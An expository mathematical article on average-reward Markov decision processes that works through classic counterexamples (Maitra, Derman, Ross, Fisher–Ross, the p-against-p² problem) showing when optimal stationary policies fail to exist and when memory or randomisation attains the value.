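# Average-reward objectives in Markov decision processes without optimal stationary policies

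## Average reward, and when a fixed rule is enough

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of choices made under uncertainty. At each step an agent sees the current state, picks an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. The probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the action. Typical problems are when to replace an ageing machine and how much stock a warehouse should hold.

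Many such problems have no natural end, and adding up an endless stream of rewards often gives infinity. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace the two standard alternatives to the years around 1960. Bellman, and then Blackwell, studied discounting, in which a reward is multiplied by a factor β between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Howard studied the average reward per step. The average gives early rewards no advantage over late ones, which suits anyone who cares about how a system runs in the long term, but it also means that no finite stretch of the run, however long, affects the score.

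If the state and action sets are both finite, some fixed rule from states to actions earns as high an average reward as any other policy. An optimal policy may not exist if either set is infinite, as Feinberg, Kasyanov and Paliichuk (2024) note in their survey of earlier work in *Average-Cost MDPs with Infinite State and Action Sets*.

Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, give an example of an MDP with two states. In state 1, the agent can stay there for a reward of 1, or move to state 2 for a reward of 0. State 2 has a single action, which gives a reward of 3/2 and keeps the agent there forever.

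An agent that never leaves state 1 averages 1. An agent that leaves at the first step receives 0, 3/2, 3/2, and so on, and its average tends to 3/2. An agent that leaves at step one million has the same limiting average, because the early 1s don't affect the limit. The best possible average is 3/2, and the rule "in state 1, leave" achieves it. Each step of waiting before leaving loses the agent half a unit of reward but doesn't change its long-run average. This is the simplest case of deferral, which means putting off a reward, a duty or a penalty to a later step.

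### What a policy may depend on

A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy chooses based only on the current state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, like "leave", and randomised if it picks according to fixed probabilities, like "toss a coin at every step and leave on heads".

A Markov policy may also use the number of steps taken so far, so it amounts to a rule with a clock: "stay for 99 steps, then leave". A history-dependent policy may use everything the agent has seen and done. "Replace the machine after its third breakdown" is one, if the state records only the machine's present condition. Formally, such a policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to every finite history of states and actions. Every stationary policy is also a Markov policy, and every Markov policy is also a history-dependent one, so "all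 policies" means the history-dependent class. (The vocabulary varies. Flesch and colleagues write "pure strategy" where others write "deterministic policy", and Feinberg and colleagues reserve "deterministic" for policies that are stationary as well.)

With k states and m actions in each, there are m^k deterministic stationary policies. If policies can also depend on time, there are infinitely many, because even the two-state example has a different policy for each possible leaving time. Much of the theory of finite Markov decision processes relies on this difference.

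### Streams whose average never settles

The average reward of a stream r₁, r₂, r₃, … is the limit of (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n as n grows. This limit does not always exist. For example, a stream can alternate between blocks of 1s and 0s, with each block twice as long as the one before (one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on). Its running average never converges, because it is exactly 1/3 at the end of every block of 0s (1/3, 5/15, 21/63, …), while its values at the ends of the blocks of 1s (1, 5/7, 21/31, …) tend to 2/3.

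The lower limit, or liminf, is the highest level that the running average eventually stays above, give or take any small margin. For this stream, the liminf is 1/3 and the upper limit, or limsup, is 2/3. Longer blocks can widen the gap between them. If the k-th block is k times as long as everything before it, the liminf is 0 and the limsup is 1. The two limits differ only if the blocks grow fast enough. With lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, …, each block is soon a tiny share of the total, and the average converges to 1/2.

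An agent with a clock can produce any of these streams in an MDP with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 1. No stationary policy can do this in a finite MDP, because its expected average reward always converges. When the average has no limit, "average reward" means the liminf unless the limsup is named. The liminf is the more cautious choice because rises in the average that are later reversed don't increase it.

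Randomness makes the average reward ambiguous in a second way. One can average the expected rewards at each step, or take the average along each run and then its expectation. Suppose the agent in the one-state problem chooses its first action by flipping a fair coin. If the first reward is 1, it follows the doubling stream above, and if it is 0, it follows the same stream with 0s and 1s exchanged. The expected reward is 1/2 at every step, so the average of these expectations is also 1/2. But in every run, the running average has a liminf of 1/3 and a limsup of 2/3, so it never converges.

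For bounded rewards, the four numbers from lowest to highest are always the expected run-by-run liminf, the liminf of the averaged expectations, the limsup of the averaged expectations, and the expected run-by-run limsup. In the coin example they are 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3. The discussion below follows the usual convention of averaging the expected rewards, except where a run-by-run average is specified.

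The value of a problem from a given starting state is the supremum of the average reward over all policies. A policy is optimal if it attains the value and ε-optimal if it comes within ε of it. By the definition of a supremum, an ε-optimal policy exists for every ε > 0. The definition does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists, or that stationary policies can come arbitrarily close to the value.

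### The finite theorem

With finitely many states and actions, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, from every starting state, among all policies. This result goes back to Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), which treats the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of discounted ones.

The discounted score of a reward stream r₁, r₂, r₃, … is (1−β)(r₁ + βr₂ + β²r₃ + …). The factor (1−β) makes a constant stream of 1s score 1. For any fixed β, some deterministic stationary policy is discount-optimal, because an agent faces the same problem each time it arrives in a given state, except that arriving later scales down all the remaining rewards by a common factor. An action that is best in that state at one time is therefore best there at any time.

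Suppose we pick a discount-optimal policy of this kind for each discount factor β = 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, and so on. There are infinitely many discount factors but only finitely many such policies, so we must pick at least one policy, f, infinitely often.

The remaining step is to get from discounted scores to averages. Rearranging the sum shows that the discounted score is a weighted mean of the running averages, with weight (1−β)²nβⁿ⁻¹ on the average over the first n steps. As β tends to 1, the weight shifts to averages over longer and longer stretches, so in the limit the discounted score of a stream can't fall below the liminf of its running averages or rise above their limsup.

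The average reward of any other policy, defined as a liminf, is at most the limit of that policy's discounted scores. At infinitely many of the chosen discount factors, those scores are no higher than f's. Since f is stationary and there are finitely many states, f's running averages and discounted scores converge to the same number. So f's average reward is at least as high as the other policy's.

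The argument uses finiteness first to show that a single policy is discount-optimal for a sequence of discount factors β approaching 1, and then to show that the policy's average rewards converge. In an infinite model either step can fail, and policies that are discount-optimal for β near 1 may then have low average reward.

Every finite MDP also has a deterministic stationary policy with a stronger property, Blackwell optimality, which means that the policy is discount-optimal for every β above some threshold. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) outlines the reason. From a given state, the difference between two deterministic stationary policies' discounted scores is a function of β that crosses zero only finitely often. There are finitely many pairs of such policies, so beyond the last crossing their ranking stays the same and the top policy remains optimal.

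In the two-state example, staying forever scores 1 and leaving at once scores 3β/2. The two scores are equal only at β = 2/3, and leaving is better for every larger β, so "leave" is Blackwell optimal.

Dewanto and Gallagher set out an expansion that shows how much more demanding Blackwell optimality is than average optimality. For β near 1, the total discounted reward of a stationary policy is roughly its average reward divided by (1−β), plus a constant they call the bias. The first term dominates as β tends to 1, and the bias then distinguishes policies with equal averages. The same calculation works for a policy that leaves state 1 at step n. Its average is 3/2 and its bias is −(n/2 + 1), so each step of delay lowers the bias by 1/2 without changing the average.

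A stationary policy can also delay in this way. One that leaves with probability 1/1000 at each step still has an average reward of 3/2, so it is average-optimal, but it earns about 500 fewer units of reward in expectation than a policy that leaves at once.

### One policy for every patient valuation

The choice between liminf and limsup does not matter in finite problems. Neyman (2023), in *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs*, considers scores that are additive across streams, give a constant stream of 1s the score 1, and obey what he calls the time value of money principle. Under this principle, if one stream's running total is at least as large as another's at every date, its score must be at least as high. An average over even-numbered steps violates this principle because it scores 0, 1, 0, 1, … above 1, 0, 1, 0, …, although the second stream's running total is never smaller.

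A score of this kind is a patient valuation if it gives zero weight to any finite number of early steps. Neyman proves that the patient valuations are exactly the linear scores that lie between the liminf and the limsup of the running averages for every bounded stream. Every patient valuation therefore gives the doubling stream above a value from 1/3 to 2/3, and each endpoint is attained by some patient valuation.

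His result on finite MDPs uses a single stationary policy, a Blackwell-optimal one. Write v for the value from the starting state. Then

expected run-by-run liminf under that policy ≥ v ≥ expected run-by-run limsup under any other policy.

In a finite problem, one policy does at least as well as every other, even when its long-run average is evaluated as pessimistically as possible and theirs as optimistically as possible. The same therefore holds for any evaluation between these extremes. Flesch and colleagues conclude that one deterministic stationary policy is optimal for all patient valuations at once, and that any Blackwell-optimal deterministic stationary policy has this property. An agent in a finite problem therefore doesn't need to specify which long-run average it is maximising.

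A version of this result also holds for long finite horizons. For every ε > 0, there is a horizon length beyond which the policy's expected average reward is within ε of v and no policy's expected average reward exceeds v by more than ε.

The theorem can fail without its assumptions. Flesch and colleagues built a patient score outside Neyman's bounds for which a three-state problem has no optimal policy. Neyman (2026) notes in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* that a stationary policy can take care of the distant future for a single decision maker, but that doing so in games generally requires play that depends on the history.

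### Four cases

When a problem has infinitely many states or actions, we can ask separately whether any policy attains the value and how close stationary policies can get to it. The answers divide these problems into four cases, each of which has a very small example.

1. A stationary policy attains the value. Every finite MDP is of this kind.

2. Some policy attains the value, but only by using memory, which may be no more than a clock. Suppose there is one state and an endless menu of actions, where action k pays 1 − 1/k. Every stationary policy averages less than 1. An agent that plays action 1 at step 1, action 2 at step 2 and so on falls short by 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, and since those shortfalls average out to zero, it attains 1.

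3. No policy attains the value, but stationary policies come as close as one likes. Keep the same menu and make the first choice permanent. The agent can lock in 0.99 or 0.9999 for ever, and can never have 1.

4. No policy attains the value, and only policies with memory come close. Suppose each step of work pays 1 and carries some chance of permanent ruin, after which every reward is 0. The agent can make the chance as small as it likes but never zero. Any fixed chance, repeated for ever, ends in ruin and an average of 0. If the chance shrinks fast enough from step to step, the agent can expect an average as near to 1 as it likes.

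The second and third examples have identical menus, but only one lets the agent revise its choice. Under an average-reward objective, this difference alone determines whether an optimal policy exists.

Most of the classic examples minimise costs, and they stay in that form below. Changing the sign turns costs into rewards. For costs, the value is the lowest average cost that policies can reach or approach, and the limsup of average costs corresponds to the liminf of average rewards. Feinberg and colleagues use this limsup, as does Ross in *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models*.

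Two of Ross's examples show that an optimal deterministic stationary policy can fail to exist even when each state has only a few actions, if there are infinitely many states. In one of them the states are 0, 1, 2, …, and in state i the agent can stay at a cost of 1/(i+1) or climb to state i+1 at a cost of 1. (A third action, returning to state 0 at a cost of 1, is never worth taking.) A deterministic stationary policy that settles in state i has an average cost of 1/(i+1), and one that always climbs has an average cost of 1, so none achieves an average of 0. A policy that stays i times in state i before climbing does achieve it, because its total cost in each state is less than 2 while the number of steps there, i+1, grows without bound.

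That policy has to count how many times the agent has stayed in the current state, but a stationary policy can randomise instead. If the agent stays with probability i/(i+1) whenever it is in state i, it stays i times on average, and Ross notes that this policy also has average cost 0. The problem therefore belongs to the first case, but only because stationary policies may randomise.

In Ross's other example, every stationary policy, even a randomised one, has an average cost above 1/3, but a policy that also depends on the time step attains exactly 1/3.

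## Problems in which no policy is optimal

Both of Ross's examples have an optimal policy, although it must randomise or count in one and keep track of time in the other. Some problems have no optimal policy at all, even though the rewards are bounded and the agent sees the full state. This can happen with only two actions per state if there are infinitely many states, or with only three states if the agent can choose from a continuum of actions.

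### Infinitely many states: when to stop

The states are 1, 2, 3, …, and the agent starts in state 1. In state n it can continue to state n+1 for a reward of 0, or it can stop. If it stops, it receives 0 at that step and 1 − 1/n at every later step.

Stopping in state 10 gives an average of 0.9, and stopping in state 100 gives 0.99. The zero rewards before stopping don't affect the average. The agent can therefore get arbitrarily close to 1 by stopping later, and no reward is above 1, so the value is 1. If the agent never stops, its average is 0.

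No policy, with or without memory, attains the value. If the agent stops in state n, the run's average reward tends to 1 − 1/n. If it never stops, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Every run therefore has a long-run average strictly below 1. Because the rewards are bounded, the policy's average reward is the expectation of these long-run averages, so it is also strictly below 1.

We can also write down the shortfall exactly. Let sₙ be the probability that the policy stops in state n, and s∞ the probability that it never stops. Then

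average reward = Σ sₙ(1 − 1/n) = 1 − s∞ − Σ sₙ/n.

A policy could reach 1 only if s∞ and every sₙ were 0, which is impossible because they add up to 1. Liminf and limsup give the same value here because the average converges in every run.

Memory can't help, because an agent that reaches state n without stopping has always continued through states 1 to n − 1, so the state number already gives its history and the time step. Randomising doesn't help either. Suppose the agent stops in state n with probability 1/(n+1). It is certain to stop eventually, and its expected number of steps before stopping is infinite. But its expected average reward is only 2 − π²/6, or about 0.36, mainly because half of its runs end in state 1, where stopping gives no reward.

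Stationary policies can still get arbitrarily close to the value. For example, the rule "stop in any state from 100 on" gets within 0.01 of the value from every starting state. An agent has to settle for some rule of this kind, even though a later stopping point would always give a higher average reward.

The one-state menu with a permanent first choice also has no optimal policy, but for the simpler reason that it has infinitely many items and none is best. A discounting agent would therefore have no optimal policy either. In the stopping problem, the agent chooses between only two actions, and an optimal policy exists for every discount factor below 1.

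### Maitra's counterexample

The stopping problem is a version of an example from Ashok Maitra's 1964 doctoral thesis at Berkeley. The example became known through Derman's *Denumerable State Markovian Decision Processes* (1966). Blackwell and Derman had shown that if each state has finitely many actions and the costs are bounded, then for any fixed discount factor some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. Derman asked whether the same holds for the average cost, and used Maitra's example to show that it doesn't.

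In Maitra's version, each state i has a twin, i′. In state i, the agent incurs a cost of 1 and moves to either i+1 or i′. In i′, it stays forever at a cost of wᵢ per step, where wᵢ decreases towards 0 as i grows. No policy has an average cost of 0, but policies can come arbitrarily close. If wᵢ = 1/i and the reward is 1 minus the cost, this becomes the stopping problem. Hordijk (1973), in *A Sufficient Condition for the Existence of an Optimal Policy*, calls this the first counterexample, to his knowledge.

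Derman added his own example, in which the agent can reverse any decision. From state 0 it moves to state i with probability gᵢ. In state i it can stay or go back to 0, at a cost of wᵢ either way, and the costs again decrease towards zero. Under a deterministic stationary policy, the agent either ends up staying in one state for ever, incurring that state's cost at every step, or keeps returning to 0. The average cost is positive in both cases.

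A randomised stationary policy can reduce the average cost to exactly 0. Suppose gᵢ = 1/2ⁱ, and the agent leaves state i with probability 1/2ⁱ at each step. A visit to state i then lasts 2ⁱ steps on average, so each i adds one step to the expected length of a round trip from state 0. Since there are infinitely many such states, the expected length is infinite. The share of time the agent spends in any particular state, including each high-cost one, tends to 0, and the average cost is 0. Having infinitely many states with ever lower costs therefore doesn't by itself rule out an optimal policy; in Maitra's example, the agent must also commit to one of them for ever.

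### Finitely many states: a small risk of failure

Suppose there are three states: a waiting state, a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a bad state that gives 0 forever. At each step in the waiting state, the agent receives 0 and chooses a number p between 0 and 1/2. It moves to the good state with probability p and to the bad state with probability p². Otherwise it stays and chooses again.

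If the agent always chooses the same positive p, it is certain to leave eventually, and its average reward equals the probability that it ends up in the good state, p/(p + p²) = 1/(1 + p). Lowering p raises this probability because the chance of failure at each step shrinks faster than the chance of success. It also makes the wait longer, but that does not affect the average. At p = 0, however, the agent never leaves, so it never reaches the good state.

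| p | Expected steps to leave | Average reward | Discounted score, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.667 | 0.658 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.990 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.999 | 0.090 |
| 0 | never leaves | 0 | 0 |

The value is 1, and again no policy attains it. Under any policy, the average reward equals the probability of reaching the good state, so it can be 1 only if the probability of reaching the bad state is 0. But any positive p chosen in the waiting state carries a probability p² of moving to the bad state. A policy can avoid this risk only by choosing p = 0 every time, and then its average reward is 0. The same argument rules out policies that lower p from one step to the next.

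Feinberg and colleagues credit Bather, Chitashvili, and Dynkin and Yushkevich with finding that finite-state problems can fail in this way. In *Optimal decision procedures for finite markov chains. Part I* (1973), Bather showed by examples that existing methods may break down when the agent can choose from infinitely many transition matrices. In *A controlled finite Markov chain with arbitrary set of decisions* (1975), Chitashvili studied finite chains without restricting the set of actions.

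### Good policies that converge to a bad one

In both problems, the average reward is a discontinuous function of the policy, because a sequence of better and better policies converges to a bad one. A sequence of stationary policies converges if, in each state, the actions they prescribe converge. Take the policies "stop in every state from n on", for n = 1, 2, 3, .... In any given state, all but finitely many of these policies continue, so the sequence converges to "never stop". Their averages from state 1 rise towards 1, but "never stop" averages 0. In the other problem, the average is 1/(1 + p) for p > 0, which rises towards 1 as p shrinks, but the average at p = 0 is 0.

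A discounted sum of bounded rewards can't jump like this. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.99, everything after step 1,000 contributes less than 0.00005 to the discounted score, so two policies that behave almost identically for the first 1,000 steps must have almost the same score. An agent that plans to stop in state 5,000 scores almost nothing, because it behaves exactly like one that never stops during those steps. The last column of the table shows the same effect. As p shrinks, the discounted score eventually falls to 0, while the average rises to 1 before it drops.

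Continuity matters because a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The interval from 0 to 1/2 is compact, and so is the set of deterministic stationary policies if each state has finitely many actions. A discounting agent therefore has a best policy in both problems.

The discount-optimal policy changes with the discount factor β. In the stopping problem, the optimal policy stops in the first state numbered at least 1/√(1−β), which is state 10 for β = 0.99, state 100 for β = 0.9999 and state 1,000 for β = 0.999999. In the p-against-p² problem, the best choice is p = √((1−β)/β), provided β is at least 0.8. This is about 0.1 for β = 0.99 and 0.01 for β = 0.9999. As β tends to 1, these policies converge to "never stop" and to p = 0, both of which have an average reward of 0.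 No single policy stays discount-optimal as β approaches 1, so the proof for finite problems does not apply.

Hordijk traced the discontinuity to the long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state. For problems with countably many states, finitely many actions in each and bounded costs, he proved that an optimal deterministic stationary policy exists if these shares add up to 1 under every such policy and change continuously with the policy. Any limit of discount-optimal policies, as the discount factor tends to 1, is then optimal for the average cost.

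The stopping problem violates the requirement that the shares add up to 1. An agent that never stops passes through each state once, so its long-run share of time in every state is 0. The p-against-p² problem has finitely many states, so the shares always add up to 1, but they are not continuous at p = 0. The share of time in the good state tends to 1 as p shrinks to 0, but is 0 when p = 0.

The shares can jump even if no choice is permanent. Hordijk simplified an example by Fisher and Ross to show this. The agent moves from state 0 to state i with probability 3/4ⁱ, for i = 1, 2, 3, …. In state i it has two actions. "Move" takes it back to state 0 or on to state i+1, with probability 1/2 each. "Linger" takes it back to state 0 with probability 1/2ⁱ and otherwise leaves it in state i.

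An agent that always moves takes 3 steps on average to return to state 0, so it spends 1/3 of its time there. If it instead moves in states below n and lingers from state n on, then for large n it reaches state n with a probability of about 3/2ⁿ per round trip, but stays for about 2ⁿ steps when it does. These rare visits add about 3 steps to the average round trip, however large n is. As n grows, the average return time therefore tends to 6 and the share of time in state 0 tends to 1/6, although the policies converge to "always move", whose share is 1/3.

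In finite problems, a jump can occur when a change of policy creates a new closed set, a group of states that the agent never leaves once inside. When p > 0, the good state and the bad state are each a closed set, and at p = 0 the waiting state becomes a third. Dekker (1987), in *Counter examples for compact action markov decision chains with average reward criteria*, notes that if rewards and transition probabilities are continuous in the action, and the number of minimal closed sets is continuous, then the equations for the optimal average have a solution.

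Dekker also shows that an algorithm can fail to find an optimal policy even when one exists. In his example, which Hordijk suggested, the agent can adjust its chances of ending up in a state where the reward is always 1 or one where it is always 2. Raising the chance of the better state by b raises the chance of the worse one by at least b². Another action, which is optimal, keeps the agent in a loop with an average reward of 3.

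Dekker applies policy improvement, Howard's method of starting with some policy and repeatedly switching to better actions. The method first looks for actions that lead to states with a higher average under the current policy. The loop action doesn't qualify, because it leads to a state with the same current average. The method considers immediate rewards only when no action qualifies, and this would reveal the loop. But if the method starts with a rational value of b, on the boundary where the added risk is exactly b², it can always improve b slightly. The averages keep rising but stay below 2, and the method never finds the policy that earns 3.

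### How close stationary policies can get

If there are finitely many states, stationary policies can approach the value under fairly mild assumptions. Faĭnberg (1978), in *The existence of a stationary ε-optimal policy for a finite Markov chain*, proved that a stationary ε-optimal policy exists if

- there are finitely many states,
- the action sets are compact,
- the transition probabilities depend continuously on the action, and
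- the reward functions are upper semicontinuous.

(Faĭnberg, Feĭnberg and Feinberg are transliterations of the same author's name.)

Upper semicontinuity means that the reward can jump up at a limiting action but not down. This excludes, for example, a one-state problem in which action a gives a reward of a for 0 ≤ a < 1, while action 1 gives a reward of 0. The agent has no best action in this problem, even for a single step.

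The p-against-p² problem satisfies all of these assumptions, and always choosing p = ε is an ε-optimal policy for any ε up to 1/2. Since the problem has no optimal policy, the theorem can't be strengthened to guarantee one.

Compactness of the action sets is essential. The earlier example of work that risks permanent ruin has only two states, but its set of available risks excludes zero and so isn't compact, and every stationary policy averages 0. Feĭnberg (1980), in *An ε-optimal control of finite Markov chain with average reward criterion*, covers problems of this kind. He shows that a non-randomised Markov ε-optimal policy exists when there are finitely many states and the action sets are measurable subsets of a Polish space, a broad class that includes the real line and any countable list. Such a policy chooses each action using only the current state and the time.

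An agent can also perform nearly optimally with kinds of memory other than a clock. *Finite state Markov decision models with average reward criteria* (1994) proves that, for arbitrary actions and bounded rewards, nearly optimal strategies exist in any class where the agent has different information about the past at different steps of a run.

These guarantees fail with infinitely many states. In *Semi-Markov decision processes with denumerable state space, unbounded one-step costs*, Tijms (1979) cites Ross for examples with finite action sets and bounded costs in which no randomised stationary policy comes within some fixed ε of the minimal average cost. Feĭnberg constructed a problem with countably many states and finite action sets in which even randomised Markov policies can't be ε-optimal.

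Feĭnberg's result depends on requiring one policy to do well from every starting state. Tijms explains that when the starting state is fixed, for any history-dependent policy there is a randomised Markov policy with the same probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step. The two policies therefore earn the same expected rewards.

### When compact action sets do give an optimum

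Feinberg and colleagues identify two cases in which finite-state problems with compact action sets do have an optimal policy. One depends on the geometry of the available transition probabilities, and the other on whether the agent can recover from a bad outcome.

Feinberg (1975) proved the geometric result in *On finite state Markovian decision processes with compact decision sets*. He assumed that transitions are continuous, that rewards are upper semicontinuous, and that the set of available transition probabilities in each state has finitely many extreme points. An extreme point is one that is not a mixture of other points in the set.

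The p-against-p² problem fails this condition because its set of options has infinitely many extreme points. With the chance of moving to the good state on one axis and the chance of moving to the bad state on the other, the agent's options form a piece of the parabola y = x². No point on the parabola is a mixture of other points on it, so every option is an extreme point.

Suppose instead that the risk of moving to the bad state is p/10. The options now form a line segment, and only its ends are extreme points. Every positive p leads to the good state with probability 10/11, or about 0.909, so p = 1/2 is optimal. The average reward still drops to 0 at p = 0, but this no longer prevents an optimum, because making p smaller doesn't improve the odds.

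Feinberg's 1975 paper gives an alternative to the extreme-point condition, requiring that every stationary policy have exactly one ergodic class, a closed set of states where the agent eventually ends up. *Existence of a Stationary Control for a Markov Chain* (1967) had also required that there be no transient states, states that the agent eventually leaves for good, but Feinberg allowed them. The p-against-p² problem doesn't meet Feinberg's condition either, since the agent can end up in one of two states.

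The other case Feinberg and colleagues identify is communicating models, the subject of Bather's *Optimal Decision Procedures for Finite Markov Chains. Part II* (1973). A model is communicating if, for any two states, some policy takes the agent from one to the other with positive probability. The p-against-p² problem is not communicating because the agent can't leave the good state or the bad state.

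Suppose we add an action in each of these states that returns the agent to the waiting state for a reward of 0. The agent can now choose p = 1/2, return whenever it lands in the bad state, and stay in the good state. Each attempt succeeds with probability 2/3, so the agent needs 1.5 attempts on average and is certain to succeed eventually. Its average reward is exactly 1. A failed attempt takes only a finite number of steps, so the agent has no reason to make p very small.

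## How a policy with a clock reaches a value that stationary policies only approach

The stopping problem has no optimal policy because the agent can stop only once. If it could later leave a good state for a better one, it would never have to settle for any one state and might reach the value exactly. A deterministic stationary policy can't use this freedom because it must either stay in a state forever or leave it immediately.

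### Longer and longer stays

Ross's climbing problem is of this kind. In state i, the agent either stays at a cost of 1/(i+1) or climbs at a cost of 1. The policy that stays i times in state i before climbing can be implemented with only a clock.

Starting in state 0, the agent climbs at steps 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on, and stays at every other step. After m states it has taken 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m+1)/2 steps and paid less than 2 in each state, so

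average cost < 2m / (m(m+1)/2) = 4/(m+1).

After 100 states, or 5,050 steps, the average cost is under 0.04. It can't rise much during the next state, because the agent adds less than 2 to its total cost there. The average therefore tends to 0.

Any schedule reaches the same limit if the stays grow without bound, because the cost of each climb is then spread over more and more steps, and each stay has a lower cost per step than the one before. All such policies are optimal, but they converge at very different speeds. With i stays in state i, the average cost after a million steps is about 0.003. With 2ⁱ stays in state i, it is still about 0.05, because the agent climbs too rarely and spends most of its time in states it could have left long before.

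### How randomising imitates a count

Ross's randomised stationary policy, which stays in state i with probability i/(i+1), has the same expected time and cost in each state as the counting policy, but the actual time in each state varies from run to run. The agent takes 5,050 steps on average to get through the first 100 states, with a standard deviation of about 577 steps, or 11% of the average. This percentage shrinks as the agent passes through more states, because long and short stays increasingly cancel out.

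We can also check the limit directly. At each step in state i, the agent incurs a cost of 1 with probability 1/(i+1) and a cost of 1/(i+1) otherwise, so its expected cost is less than 2/(i+1). The agent is certain to leave every state eventually and never returns to a lower one, so the state number grows without bound. The expected cost per step therefore tends to 0, and so does the average.

This works because the state number records the agent's progress, so the policy can make climbs rarer over time by making them rarer in higher states. If the agent climbed with the same probability c in every state, its average loss would never fall below c per step.

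The best-known textbook version is Example 8.10.2 in Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes* (1994). It is Ross's problem with rewards instead of costs, states numbered from 1, and no action that returns to the start. In state i, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 − 1/i or move up for a reward of 0. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) restates the example and notes that deterministic stationary policies can average only 0 or 1 − 1/i, while a history-dependent policy attains the optimal average of 1.

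Puterman's example shows that agents that can't randomise need memory, though it is sometimes read as showing this for all agents. An agent that stays in state i with probability (i−1)/i also averages 1, by the same calculation as in Ross's problem. The only difference from the stopping problem is that the agent can leave a state after it has started collecting rewards there.

### An example in which randomising fails too

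Derman asked in 1966 whether a nonstationary policy could do strictly better than every stationary policy, including randomised ones. Ross gave an example in his 1967 report, and Fisher and Ross (1968) published one in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes* as the answer to Derman's question.

In the report's example, the states are 0, 1, 2, … and a parking state i′ for each i ≥ 1. The agent starts in state 0 and incurs a penalty of 1 whenever it is there. No other state carries a penalty, so the aim is to keep the agent away from state 0 for as long as possible.

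- In state 0 the agent has no choice. It moves to state 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise remains in state 0.
- In state i it can climb, which takes it to state i+1 with probability 1/2 and back to state 0 with probability 1/2.
- In state i it can instead park, which takes it to i′ with probability 1 − 1/2ⁱ and back to state 0 with probability 1/2ⁱ.
- In i′ it again has no choice. At each step it stays with probability 1 − 1/2ⁱ and goes back to state 0 with probability 1/2ⁱ.

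Parking in a high state i is valuable because it keeps the agent away from state 0 for 2ⁱ steps on average. But the agent seldom gets that high, because each attempt to climb has an even chance of sending it back to state 0.

A trip is the sequence of steps from one visit to state 0 to the next. Each trip has a cost of 1, so the average cost per step under a stationary policy is 1 divided by the mean length of a trip. An agent that never parks has a 1/2 chance of ending the trip at every step, so its trips last 2 steps on average.

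Now suppose the agent parks in state i and climbs in every other state. It reaches state i with probability 1/2ⁱ. From there the rest of the trip lasts 2ⁱ steps on average instead of 2, so

mean trip length = 2 + (2ⁱ − 2)/2ⁱ = 3 − 2¹⁻ⁱ,

and the average cost is 1/(3 − 2¹⁻ⁱ).

| State where the agent parks | Chance of reaching it on a trip | Mean trip length | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.5 |
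| 2 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2.75 | 0.364 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 2.875 | 0.348 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 2.998 | 0.3336 |
| never parks | – | 2 | 0.5 |

Parking in a higher state always lowers the cost, but never to 1/3. As i grows, these policies converge to "never park", where the cost jumps back to 1/2.

Randomising doesn't close the gap. On any one trip the agent visits each numbered state above 0 at most once before it parks or returns, so we can imagine that it tosses all its coins at the start of the trip. Let qᵢ be the probability that i is the first state in which the coins tell it to park, and let q∞ be the probability that they never do. Then the mean trip length is an average of the lengths in the table:

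mean trip length = 3 − q∞ − Σ qᵢ 2¹⁻ⁱ.

A mean trip length of 3 would require q∞ and every qᵢ to be 0, which is impossible because they add up to 1. Every stationary policy therefore has an average cost above 1/3. The stopping problem has no optimal policy for the same reason. For example, an agent that parks with probability 1/2 in every state has qᵢ = 1/2ⁱ, a mean trip length of 7/3 and an average cost of 3/7, or about 0.429.

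Randomising worked in the climbing problem because the agent never returned to a lower state. Here the agent keeps returning to state 0, and the state does not indicate how much time has passed, so a stationary policy has to use the same probabilities qᵢ on the thousandth trip as on the first. The agent also keeps returning to state 0 in Derman's example, but that example had a randomised optimum only because the mean length of a round trip could be made infinite, whereas in Ross's example the mean is always below 3.

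Hordijk called the Fisher and Ross example striking because under every deterministic stationary policy the agent moves among all the states, with a finite mean time to return to each. Tijms notes that this is also true of the randomised stationary policies. Every stationary policy has a higher average cost than some other stationary policy, even though the agent never gets trapped or drifts away for good.

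### A clock attains 1/3

An agent with a clock can park in higher-numbered states as time passes. For example, it could park in state 1 during the first 4 steps, in state 2 during the next 16, and in general in state k during a block of 4ᵏ steps.

Within block k, the expected number of visits to state 0 is at most (4ᵏ + 2ᵏ)/(3 − 2¹⁻ᵏ), where the extra 2ᵏ allows for the trip still under way when the block ends. The block's expected cost exceeds that of one visit every 3 steps by an amount of order 2ᵏ. Since the block has 4ᵏ steps, the excess per step roughly halves from one block to the next. After ten blocks, or 1,398,100 steps, the expected average cost is below 0.3342, and it tends to 1/3.

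No policy can achieve an average cost below 1/3. The formula for the mean trip length still holds when the probabilities qᵢ depend on the past, so the next trip from state 0 always has an expected length below 3. The agent therefore needs more than n/3 trips in expectation to fill n steps, and each trip has a cost of 1. The expected average cost is thus above 1/3 at every finite time, even under the optimal policy, which reaches 1/3 only in the limit.

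The agent must not move its parking state up too quickly. Suppose it uses state k as its parking state on the k-th trip. It then parks on that trip only with probability 1/2ᵏ. These probabilities add up to 1, so with probability one it parks only finitely many times. After the last time, its trips average 2 steps and its average cost tends to 1/2. This happens even though the expected length of the k-th trip, 3 − 2¹⁻ᵏ, tends to 3, which might suggest an average cost of 1/3.

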